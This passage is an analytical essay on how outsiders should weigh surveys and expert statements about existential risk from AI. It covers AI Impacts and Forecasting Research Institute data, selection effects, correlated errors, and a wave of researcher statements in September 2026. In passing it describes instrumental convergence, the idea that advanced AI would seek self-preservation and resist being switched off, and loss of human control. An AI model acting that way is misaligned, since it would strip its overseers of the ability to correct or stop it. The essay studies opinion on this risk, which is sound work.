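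Some sceptics have no such stake. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy, in a post listed under Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI safety*. Someone can accept this objection without thinking the danger is small. These sceptics also have ties to one another. Princeton CITP records that Ahmed and her co-authors were colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, which Narayanan directs. The paper by Ahmed and colleagues also appeared in the same special issue of a journal as a well-known attack by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres on the ideology behind advanced AI, and Burrell and Metcalf introduced the issue. These ties don't show that anyone copied anyone, but critics use the same kind of evidence against people alarmed about AI.

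Deference is the hardest influence to detect. In 2015 Andrew Ng, one of the best-known teachers of machine learning, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Many people have since repeated the comparison. Those who repeat it only because Ng is eminent are followers in Goldman's sense, as are those who repeat Bostrom's argument only because he is eminent.

The sceptics give different reasons, which strengthens their case. Some think that today's methods will never produce anything clever enough to be dangerous. The Los Angeles Times reports another reason, that even a very strong AI would need people to build and run things in the physical world, which would make it easy to stop. Either reason would be enough if it were right. If each had a 60 percent chance of being right and they were independent, the chance that both were wrong would be only 16 percent.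 But if today's methods did fall short, that would only postpone the danger until someone found better ones.

### Opinions that go against expectation

A small calculation can combine the two tests. Suppose an outsider can roughly estimate how often people in each of three positions become alarmed if the arguments for the danger are sound, and how often if they are unsound. The figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values.

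| Person | Alarmed if sound | Alarmed if unsound | Her alarm multiplies the odds by | Her lack of concern multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of an AI safety circle | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Researcher without ties to either camp | 30% | 5% | 6 | 0.74 |
| Investor in AI companies | 10% | 2% | 5 | 0.92 |

About fifteen alarmed members of the circle provide as much evidence as one alarmed researcher without ties, even if the fifteen judged separately. An unconcerned investor provides almost none. In both camps, people whose views go against what their position would lead us to expect provide much better evidence. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who know the alignment literature as insiders, argued in a 2023 essay that AI is easy to control. On these figures, their dissent should count for more than that of a researcher who has never worked on the subject.

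People whose views go against what their background would predict don't necessarily have good judgment, and an outsider may misread that background. Ben Goertzel, who now ridicules people alarmed about AI, was once research director of Yudkowsky's institute, but he has also spent decades trying to build human-level AI. His lack of concern looks like strong evidence given the first fact, but is what anyone would expect given the second.

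### Why a shared origin does not show a view false

Gebru and Torres trace the ambition to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly anything people can, to a group of movements they call the TESCREAL bundle. It includes transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper, Jaiswal (2025) reports their argument that these movements descend from early twentieth-century eugenics, share members and depend on the same billionaires. They also argue that talk of apocalypse lets companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while releasing unsafe products.

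If all of that is true, it would be a reason to count many believers as few, but not a reason to think they are wrong. If the movement would have produced its belief whether or not the danger was real, the belief has a likelihood ratio of 1, and an outsider should return to the credence she had before she heard of the movement. To go lower, she would need some reason to think the movement is more likely to hold such beliefs when they are false. Even then, she could still assess its arguments on their merits.

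Statistics also has roots in eugenics. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page about the paper kept by Gebru's institute, DAIR, links to an essay by Aubrey Clayton on how eugenics shaped the field. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the idea of correlation, and correlation works just as well despite that origin.

The bundle also doesn't explain who is alarmed about AI. Gebru and Torres's list of influential figures includes Jaan Tallinn, who funds work on existential risk, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who argued in 2023 that AI would save the world. If a common origin produced both opinions, it can't be a reason to reject only one of them.

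### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were gambling with people's lives, and that AI's builders earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within three days several well-known researchers had said something similar. To news readers, this looked like a sudden wave of opinion.

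Coxon's general worry was predictable from his background. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he read *Superintelligence* at school and later joined a community of rationalists in London, part of the movement that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings. Goertzel (2026) goes further in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, calling him a long-time believer who entered the companies to change them from within. Goertzel cites a 2022 scholarship of $20,159 from Moskovitz's foundation, though he admits that the exact figure is "online gossip".

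The rest of the profile doesn't fit an infiltrator well. Coxon spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires its basic abilities, and stayed when a friend urged him to leave because the work was dangerous. A former colleague called him a "normal researcher". He had assumed that governments would slow development if necessary, and he says progress came faster than he expected. An observer in 2022 could have guessed that he thought AI might be dangerous, but probably not that he would resign over it.

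Money doesn't explain the resignation either. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic by leaving. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* adds that the equity would have vested two months later, and that he still owns shares in OpenAI, which his warning could only harm. His sacrifice is good evidence that he is sincere but much weaker evidence that he is right, since people also make sacrifices for false beliefs, and he told Axios he hadn't personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety.

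Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon 83 minutes later, going by the times shown in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He would have formed this view earlier, since he had worked at Yudkowsky's institute and had studied how AI systems might acquire the wrong goals since at least 2019. The table shows what was new in four of the statements and what was not.

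| Who | Statement in September 2026 | Older view | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% within a decade | Had long worked on the danger | Self-improvement of AI is going faster than Anthropic expected |
| Paul Christiano | "Meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon | Had long believed in the danger | The nearness of the date |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is a reasonable estimate of the chance of extinction | Gave 10 to 20% in late 2024 | Nothing in the figure |
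| Alex Turner | Coxon is right that many researchers believe this | Had studied power-seeking AI since his doctorate | He had left Google DeepMind in June |

Christiano's remark comes from Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Christiano's and Hubinger's statements contain a new judgment about timing, and many other researchers had seen the same progress and the same summer of incidents. Turner had also shown that he can reject a bad argument for his own side, in a long 2024 post arguing that many arguments for existential risk from AI are wrong.

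After the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe, the economist Timur Kuran described how people who have hidden an opinion reveal it once others do, because speaking has become safer. The September statements look more like that than like a cascade in the economists' sense, which would have required people to abandon their own evidence in favour of Coxon's. Coxon himself said that senior people voice fears in private that they soften for the press. If so, the earlier public record understated the alarm inside the companies, and the September statements corrected it. They are new evidence for someone who didn't know what these researchers thought, but anyone who had followed Hinton and Hubinger for years learned little from them about the danger. The statements are also not a fair sample of opinion, because colleagues who thought Coxon was wrong had less reason to speak.

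The statements also differ from one another more than the headlines suggest. Zeteo's title refers to nine experts who warn that AI could kill us all very soon, but one of them, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, wrote that he didn't know how likely he thought extinction was. Common Dreams quotes Jonathan Richard Schwarz, who left Google DeepMind because the laboratories concentrate too much power. By contrast, Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70 percent without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

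Several of the statements are mainly about what other people believe. Coxon wrote about "the people building AI", Turner about "many researchers", and Anna Wang of Anthropic about a common sentiment among her peers. Insiders are good sources on their colleagues' opinions, and better at reporting those than at predicting the future. But Coxon, Hubinger and Wang all worked at Anthropic that summer, so they may have had many of the same worried colleagues in mind.

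## How to weigh considered against unexamined opinions on AI

In a survey, a researcher who has spent a year on the arguments about AI risk counts as much as one who first thought about them when she read the question. The optimal weighting rule would give more weight to whichever of them is more often right, but nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes. An outsider therefore needs some visible sign of competence. One possible sign is that a person holds a *considered opinion*, formed after examining the main arguments and evidence, rather than a first reaction or a borrowed view.

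Giving more weight to people who know the arguments usually moves the count towards alarm, because they tend to worry more. How much this should influence an outsider depends on how strong the tendency is and what causes it.

### Building AI and predicting its effects

People get good at judgments they can check. An engineer soon finds out whether a new training method works, but she gets no such feedback on her forecasts of what AI will do to society, so publishing AI research may not make her informed enough to judge that question. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research, not in forecasting, who may know little about the non-technical factors that affect the future of AI. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 80,000 predictions from 284 political and economic experts over two decades. Overall, the experts did no better than simple rules, such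 as assuming that present trends would continue.

AI researchers' forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023 AI Impacts asked a random half of its respondents how likely machines were to outperform people at every task within a given number of years, and the other half how many years it would take for that chance to reach a given level. The first group put a 50% chance 34 years away, and the second group put it 17 years away. In the 2024 wave, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), researchers still expected machines to master every occupation 56 years after mastering every task.

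AI researchers with long experience aren't more concerned than others. In 2023, 58 percent of all respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 48 percent of those who had worked in their field for twenty years or more.

The case that AI is dangerous combines claims about how capable it will become, whether its goals will go wrong and whether anyone could stop it. People who train models have useful experience of the first two, but probably know less than historians or security analysts about how governments and companies would react. People who have studied the arguments about AI risk have at least thought about all three, though they have no forecasting record either.

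### Familiarity and concern

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics. Respondents rated their familiarity with four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. The safety terms included *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. They also included *scalable oversight*, which refers to methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

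About 63 percent of respondents to Field's survey had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Field writes in the abstract that only 21 percent had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were also less likely to think that others overstate the catastrophic risks. That correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers.

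Even this may come mostly from a handful of people. The safety researchers in the sample disagreed strongly that the risks are overstated, with an average rating of 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. All nine of the safety researchers' average ratings are exact multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. I estimate from these averages that simply being a safety researcher correlates at about −0.4 with believing the risks are overstated.

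If those seven also know the vocabulary far better than everyone else, they could account for most of the −0.23 even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents. The Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship funded the survey and supplied most of the safety researchers in it.

Knowing a term is also an imperfect sign of having thought about the idea. Only 37 percent of respondents knew more about instrumental convergence than its name, yet 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is much of what the term means. The vocabulary comes from the AI safety literature, so testing people on it partly measures whether they belong to the AI safety community. Field didn't test whether the worried respondents knew the best objections to their own view.

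AI Impacts asked more directly how much thought people had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. In 2023, those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median probability of 9 percent to extinction or similar disempowerment, and those who had thought about it little gave 5 percent. On the broader question about the long-run effects of AI, the median probability of extremely bad outcomes was 5 percent in both groups. Grace and colleagues also print a table in which 71 percent of those who had thought more gave such outcomes more than a 10 percent chance, against 34 percent of those who had thought less. These two results conflict, because if a group's median was 5 percent, at most half of its members can have given more than 10 percent.

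Considered and unexamined opinions among AI authors differ on some questions, but only slightly. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) goes further, citing Field as showing that experts disagree partly because they have had different exposure to the main safety arguments. A correlation can't show that, since concern may also lead people to seek out the arguments.

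### Who chooses to study the danger

Suppose 20 of 100 researchers find AI alarming at first sight. Half of them study the arguments, but only one in eight of the other 80 does. Of the 20 people who have studied the arguments, 10 are alarmed, compared with 10 of the 80 who haven't. The informed group is four times as likely to be alarmed, although nobody has changed their mind.

Other fields have the same problem. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2009 survey of professional philosophers, most specialists in the philosophy of religion favoured theism, while most philosophers as a whole favoured atheism. The specialists may know good arguments that their colleagues don't, or religious people may be more likely to choose the subject. Grace and colleagues write of their own respondents that thinking more about a topic presumably improves predictions, but people may think about AI risk because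 they are already concerned.

A person's motive for studying a question doesn't determine what she will conclude, however. Suppose that 5 percent of worried people who study the arguments stop worrying if the arguments are sound, and 30 percent stop if they are unsound. Finding that someone is still worried afterwards multiplies the odds that the arguments are sound by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, while finding that she has stopped worrying divides them by 6. If hardly anybody stops worrying whether or not the arguments are sound, the first ratio is close to 1, and a worried person's considered opinion adds little evidence to her first impression.

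A quick dismissal can also be a skilled judgment. A physicist who rejects a perpetual-motion machine without reading the plans relies on general knowledge that covers every such machine. An AI researcher who rejects the risk arguments after ten minutes may be doing something similar, but only if her knowledge covers systems nobody has built yet.

### How to separate selection from persuasion

To find out how studying the arguments changes people's opinions, a researcher could record those opinions before they read anything and ask everyone again afterwards, including those who lost interest. A randomised trial would be better. She could take a large group of AI researchers, offer to pay a random half of them to spend forty hours on the best arguments from both sides, and then compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't. If selection explains the whole pattern, the two halves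 will end up equally worried.

Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 20 percent of researchers are alarmed, 60 percent of those invited accept, and study raises the alarmed share among those who accept by five points. The alarmed share would be only three points higher in the invited half than in the other. Detecting that difference reliably would take nearly 3,000 people in each half, though measuring everyone's opinion beforehand would reduce the number.

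Even a clear result would show only that the arguments persuade people. To learn whether studying them makes people more accurate, the researcher would need to ask questions whose answers can be checked, such as what AI systems will do in the next two years.

Field's survey contained a small randomised trial. Respondents rated nine statements about AI, read a short passage assigned at random, and rated the statements again. The passages came from a piece on AI alignment by Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, and a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but the change wasn't statistically significant. Field takes this as a sign of firmly held worldviews. But only 87 people got that far, about 22 per passage, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect. Each person also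 read for less than five minutes, so the trial gives little evidence about the effect of months of study.

A Delphi study also records opinions before and after engagement, because experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's reasons in between. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round study with 272 experts, run in late 2025. The panel estimated a 21.5 percent chance that dangerous AI capabilities will cause catastrophic harm, such as a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, within five years. That figure doesn't show whether reading the reasons changed anyone's mind, but the data are public, so someone could compare the rounds.

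### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, describes surveys of an audience before and after it heard the case for alarm. Soares, who runs the institute that Yudkowsky founded, spoke for 13 minutes at Harvard in March 2026 about his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both surveys.

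The respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or similar disempowerment was already about 50 percent before the talk, and rose to about 70 percent. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose more because respondents chose among seven ranges, so it moved up a whole range when a few people changed their answers. Of the 89 respondents, 54 didn't change theirs.

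| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The results fit both selection and persuasion. Before the talk, people who had heard little about the arguments gave estimates about as high as people who had heard a great deal. These newcomers were already worried when they came, as selection predicts. The event then raised their estimates most, which looks like persuasion.

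However, there was no control group, and people who have just listened to an author may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. The two experts who lowered their estimates are too few to show a trend. An hour with an advocate for one side, even one who is questioned well, is not enough to examine the main arguments, so the newcomers' new estimates can hardly count as considered opinions yet.

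### Months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how people predict such events, has brought sceptics and worried experts together for much longer. The 169 participants in its 2022 tournament included specialists in AI and other dangers, as well as *superforecasters*, who have an outstanding record on short-term questions. Over several months they made forecasts, worked in teams, exchanged reasons and earned rewards for good forecasts and for persuading others.

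The views of superforecasters and AI experts barely converged after they exchanged arguments. Karger and colleagues reported final median estimates for extinction caused by AI of 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among AI experts. These sceptics had read the arguments, so ignorance can't be the main reason for their scepticism. The worried experts had also faced criticism.

When the institute later checked the forecasts due by 2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and there was no clear relation between people's accuracy and their estimates of extinction risk. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and the specialists 8.6 percent, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. The specialists were less wrong, but neither forecast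 is good evidence that anyone could reliably predict AI progress three years ahead, let alone eighty.

In 2023 the institute tried again with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 22 people and had them read and argue for eight weeks. The worried half were all specialists in the field, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

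The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The institute calculated that one of the best of these would be expected to narrow the twenty-point gap between the two groups by only about one percentage point. Much of the gap seems to come from what people expected before they looked at the arguments, such as how often dramatic predictions come true. But the organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so the result can't show how an ordinary AI researcher would respond to the same eight weeks.

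The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers a survey from May and June 2026, reports each group's median estimate of the chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage: 62 percent for experts, 70 percent for superforecasters and 35 percent for the public. The experts, who know the technology, and the superforecasters, who forecast for a living, gave similar estimates, though the superforecasters were more worried. This kind of accident has many precedents, which may make agreement easier.

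The median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. That difference is larger than the gap between AI authors who have thought a lot about the danger and those who haven't. An outsider can't simply average the two figures, because the panel hasn't given a plain probability of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert expects 23 percent of the panel to say in 2030 that events came closest to the rapid scenario, which is not the same as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

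### What the weights do

Suppose 100 researchers say whether advanced AI is a serious danger to humanity. Twenty have studied the arguments, and 14 of those say yes. Of the other 80, 24 say yes. The plain count is 38 to 62. If each informed opinion counts for *w* ordinary ones,

alarmed share = (14*w* + 24) / (20*w* + 80)

The two sides balance if each informed researcher's opinion counts four times as much as each of the others'. That weight would be appropriate if informed researchers judge such questions correctly 60 percent of the time and the others 52.5 percent. If the others are right only 51 percent of the time, the weight should be about ten.

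Weights like these assume that people's errors are independent, but the informed group's errors probably aren't, because its members read the same few authors. In a discussion of *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which covers the February 2026 summit, someone involved in the survey conceded that recent reading must have influenced some attendees, but argued that many had already considered the questions. If the 20 members' errors have a correlation of 0.2, the group counts as about 4.2 independent people. The table gives the alarmed share of the total weight.

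| Weight of an informed opinion | Everyone independent | Correlation of 0.2 among the informed | Correlation of 0.2 within each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 32% | 49% |
| 4 | 50% | 37% | 61% |
| 10 | 59% | 44% | 66% |

When only the informed opinions are correlated, they need a weight of about 19 to balance the rest. But the other 80 researchers also share teachers, employers and habits of thought. At the same correlation they count as only 4.8 independent people, so their fourfold advantage in numbers almost disappears and the weights determine the result.

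With competences of 0.6 for the informed group and 0.51 for the uninformed, an outsider who starts at even odds would end with a credence in the informed group's view of about 0.88 if everyone judges independently, 0.35 if only the informed opinions are correlated, and 0.65 if opinions are correlated within both groups. These figures are rough because the effective number of independent opinions is only approximate for yes-or-no votes.

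If the informed group is more alarmed only because worried people are more likely to study AI, then study has taught its members nothing, and their opinions should get a weight of one, the same as unexamined opinions. The evidence so far gives little support for a weight as high as ten. AI authors who have thought more about the risk give estimates that are slightly higher or about the same, and in the 2022 tournament the specialists were no more accurate overall than the superforecasters.

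The six informed researchers who aren't alarmed must get the same weight as the 14 who are. An observer who assumes that anyone who understood the arguments would be worried will count those six as uninformed. If informed opinions get a weight of ten and everyone's opinion is independent, that mistake alone raises the alarmed share from 59 to 73 percent.

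## How far the counts on AI risk should move an outsider

The 100 researchers in that example answered yes or no, but surveys about AI risk usually ask for a percentage, so someone has to decide which percentages count as alarmed. A researcher who answers 10 percent thinks catastrophe is slightly less likely than a fair coin landing heads three times in a row. She would say no if asked whether AI will destroy humanity, and probably yes if asked whether the danger deserves attention.

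### What a 10 percent answer is a vote for

In September 2026, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), an online panic followed when millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely calculate the risk of human extinction. The AI Impacts survey of December 2024 shows how much a count of estimates of this risk depends on the cutoff. The first row of the table uses the quartiles Hanania gives, and the other two use figures from Portfolio.

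| Cutoff for "alarmed" | At or above it | Below it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | at least 75% | at most 25% |
| 10 percent | 51% | 49% |
| 25 percent | 26% | 74% |

The same answers give a majority of three to one with a cutoff of 1 percent and a minority of about one to three with a cutoff of 25 percent.

The 51 percent figure also combines answers to all three wordings of the question, one of which asked only about the next 100 years. AI Impacts concedes that respondents may have assigned little of their probability to literal extinction, since several wrote about other outcomes in their comments.

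A respondent's estimate also depends on what she expects governments to do. A commenter on Hanania's essay pointed out that some low estimates probably assume governments will restrict the technology. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, the panel gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if the world carries on as usual, but only 5 of the 24 if people take pragmatic precautions. AI Impacts did not tell its respondents which case to assume. A researcher who answers 2 percent because she expects strict regulation therefore counts as unconcerned, even though her reasoning supports regulation.

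A high estimate also doesn't commit anyone to a policy. In the AI Impacts survey, 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance, but only 34 percent said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. At least one respondent in six must therefore have given a high estimate without preferring a slower pace. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That majority can't simply be added to the 51 percent, because a person might want to slow down over job losses while thinking extinction very unlikely.

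Some researchers would rather give no figure. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet. Some put the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050 at 60 to 80 percent, some called it low, and others said that people know too little to make an estimate. Hinton partly shares this last view. He told the BBC that 10 percent was "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Nearly everyone in the AI Impacts survey entered a number, so it can't show how many respondents would rather have given none.

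### A calculation from 1,489 answers

Suppose an outsider still wants to know whether the risk is at least 10 percent. For an event that will happen once or not at all, this has to mean that a good reasoner with all of today's evidence would put the risk at 10 percent or more. The outsider starts at even odds on that question and treats each researcher's answer as a vote on it. She also assumes that the researchers judge independently and that each has a 55 percent chance of being right.

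Fifty-one percent of 1,489 votes is about 759, which leaves 730 on the other side and a margin of roughly 30. Under the margin rule, each vote in the margin multiplies the odds by 0.55/0.45, so the outsider should put the odds that the risk is at least 10 percent at about 400 to 1.

That figure is very sensitive to rounding, because any number of votes from 752 to 766 rounds to 51 percent. With 752 votes the margin is 15 and the odds are 20 to 1. With 766 the margin is 43 and the odds are about 5,600 to 1. The two counts differ by 14 people, fewer than one in a hundred respondents.

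Like the vote of 520 to 480, the split fits her assumptions badly. Under them, about 819 researchers would have voted yes if the risk were at least 10 percent and about 670 if it were lower. The actual count, 759, is far from both. If she treats competence as unknown, as Romeijn and Atkinson do, the odds are about 3.4 to 1 instead of 400 to 1.

The odds that the risk is at least 10 percent fall further if the researchers' errors are correlated. The table gives these odds to 1, using the effective number of opinions in place of 1,489 and keeping the split at 51 to 49.

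| Correlation of errors | Effective number | Competence 0.55 | Competence 0.6 | Competence 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,489 | 400 | 175,000 | 90 billion |
| 0.01 | 94 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The outsider has to assume how correlated the researchers are and how often they are right, because nobody can check their answers. The correlation matters far more here. A correlation of 0.01 reduces the odds from 400 to 1 to 1.5 to 1. With a correlation of 0.2, the odds would be about 1.2 to 1 even if the researchers were right 90 percent of the time. The odds fall this far because a 51 to 49 split has a margin of only two votes in every hundred, so it takes a great many independent voters to provide much evidence.

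A correlation between 0.05 and 0.2 is a reasonable guess for AI researchers. Kohli's ten human labellers gave as much information as four to six independent ones, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.07 to 0.17 on a much simpler task. AI researchers share more than labellers do, including teachers, employers and arguments. The three most pessimistic people in the Nordic poll are all mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg.

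Competence matters more when the split is lopsided. With five effective opinions of competence 0.55, the survey gives odds of about 1.6 to 1 that the risk is at least 1 percent, and the same odds that it is below 25 percent. At a competence of 0.7, both odds rise to about 8 to 1. The outsider would have fair evidence that the risk is between 1 and 25 percent, but still almost none about which side of 10 percent it is on.

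### Should anyone cite these counts?

People who cite researchers' worries often make a modest claim. The introduction to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* (2023) says that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe dangers of AI, and that the statement aims to make this easier. A list of well-known names can do that without measuring anything. AI Impacts cites its survey to refute the claim that nobody in the field is worried, but says that studying the dangers more closely would often be a better response than acting on the exact numbers.

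Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, object to the probability estimates themselves. They first published the essay in July 2024 and reposted it in 2026, when they thought such figures were influencing policy more than ever. They say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic of a probability in only three ways. She can count similar past cases, as a car insurer does. She can deduce it from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroid impacts. Or she can report her own degree of belief.

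Some argue that past cases can't tell us how likely extinction by AI is, because nothing like it has happened before. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution don't show whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Nor, they say, can we deduce the probability, because nobody has a reliable theory of how AI and society will develop. That leaves degrees of belief, and Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that these need only be consistent with one another, whether or not they match reality.

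This challenges the competence of 0.55 used in the calculation above. No track record shows that AI researchers do better than a coin flip on this question. If their competence is exactly one half, the odds stay even whether five people vote or 1,489.

Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned with how governments use estimates of this kind. A state that restricts what people may do, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, owes those people a justification, and Narayanan and Kapoor think an expert's unexplained degree of belief can't provide one. They don't object to forecasting in general, or to academics or companies making such estimates, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

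A product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus replied in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that probabilities make forecasters accountable because others can check who is usually right. This is a good reply for questions that get an answer. But Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that Tetlock's method of setting a deadline and waiting doesn't work well for human extinction.

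Harford describes a project that tries to get round this problem, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which Tetlock helps to run. Its AI forecasters estimate the chance of disasters ranging from a thousand deaths to the death of a tenth of humanity. The smaller disasters are observable, so the forecasters' record on them may be some evidence of how well they predict the larger ones. They put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050. These figures aren't directly comparable with the researchers' median of 10 percent, which has no deadline and includes humanity permanently losing power without mass death. They may also depend on researchers' opinions, if the AI forecasters repeat published estimates, as Kauk suspects the models he questioned did.

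Another reply is that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies equally to low estimates. Optimists quoted by the Los Angeles Times say that most predictions of doom, such as those about nuclear power, overpopulation and the Y2K computer bug, failed because people fixed the problems in time. That argument also relies on past cases that may be nothing like AI. So a government that treats the risk as negligible also lacks a validated estimate to support its policy.

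Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that governments have to set priorities and can't act on every danger they can't rule out. They ask whether anybody would take them seriously if they predicted, without evidence, an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years. Nobody should, but if half of the astronomers who answered a survey gave a landing a 10 percent chance, a sensible government would want to know why, even if none of them could justify the figure.

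O'Donovan and colleagues doubt that researchers should be forecasting at all. They cite work in the sociology of technology predicting that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed. They also distrust assessments by anyone with a financial or political stake. They prefer surveys that ask scientists about their own field, such as a poll of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence.

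O'Donovan and colleagues use their own count, in which 3 percent of researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry, to argue that policymakers should concentrate on harms that already concern the public. But if researchers have no special knowledge of the future, their lack of concern is no more informative than their alarm. O'Donovan and colleagues have a stronger case when they complain that a single probability hides ambivalence. They cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, who classed 41 percent as seeing both high risks and high benefits.

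### Showing that a danger isn't absurd

In this dispute, a count can show that a danger isn't absurd, or it can help to estimate how large the danger is. Showing that it isn't absurd takes far fewer people.

Suppose 2 percent of informed researchers would give the danger at least a 10 percent chance if it were absurd, and half would if it weren't. An outsider picks three informed researchers at random, and all three give it at least 10 percent. If they judged independently, each answer multiplies the odds that the danger isn't absurd by 25, and the three together multiply them by about 15,600. Even if she began 0.1 percent confident that it isn't absurd, she should now be about 94 percent confident.

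An outsider who relies on three researchers has to choose them before she knows what they think. If 2 percent of researchers would believe an absurdity, that would be about 400 of the 20,000 authors AI Impacts contacted in 2023, and a campaigner could easily find three of them, or enough to fill an open letter. A survey is harder to skew this way. Even if worried people had been eight times as likely as others to answer the 2023 survey, their true share would still have been 10 percent, five times the share assumed here for an absurd belief.

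But a large sample doesn't protect the outsider against a shared mistake. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a fashion or a few persuasive books would lead half the field to take an absurd danger seriously. Then the survey can't raise her odds that the danger is real by more than a factor of 20, however many people answer it. A twentyfold increase in her odds would raise a credence of 0.1 to 0.69, but a credence of 0.001 to only 0.02.

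To move further, an outsider needs people who reached their concern about AI by different routes, as Wiener and Hinton did. Two such people can give her more evidence than another thousand answers from researchers who have read the same books.

Even then, the outsider has learned only that the danger is worth investigating. A one in a thousand chance of human extinction wouldn't be absurd either, and most of the researchers in the survey think the chance is much higher.

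### Estimating how large it is

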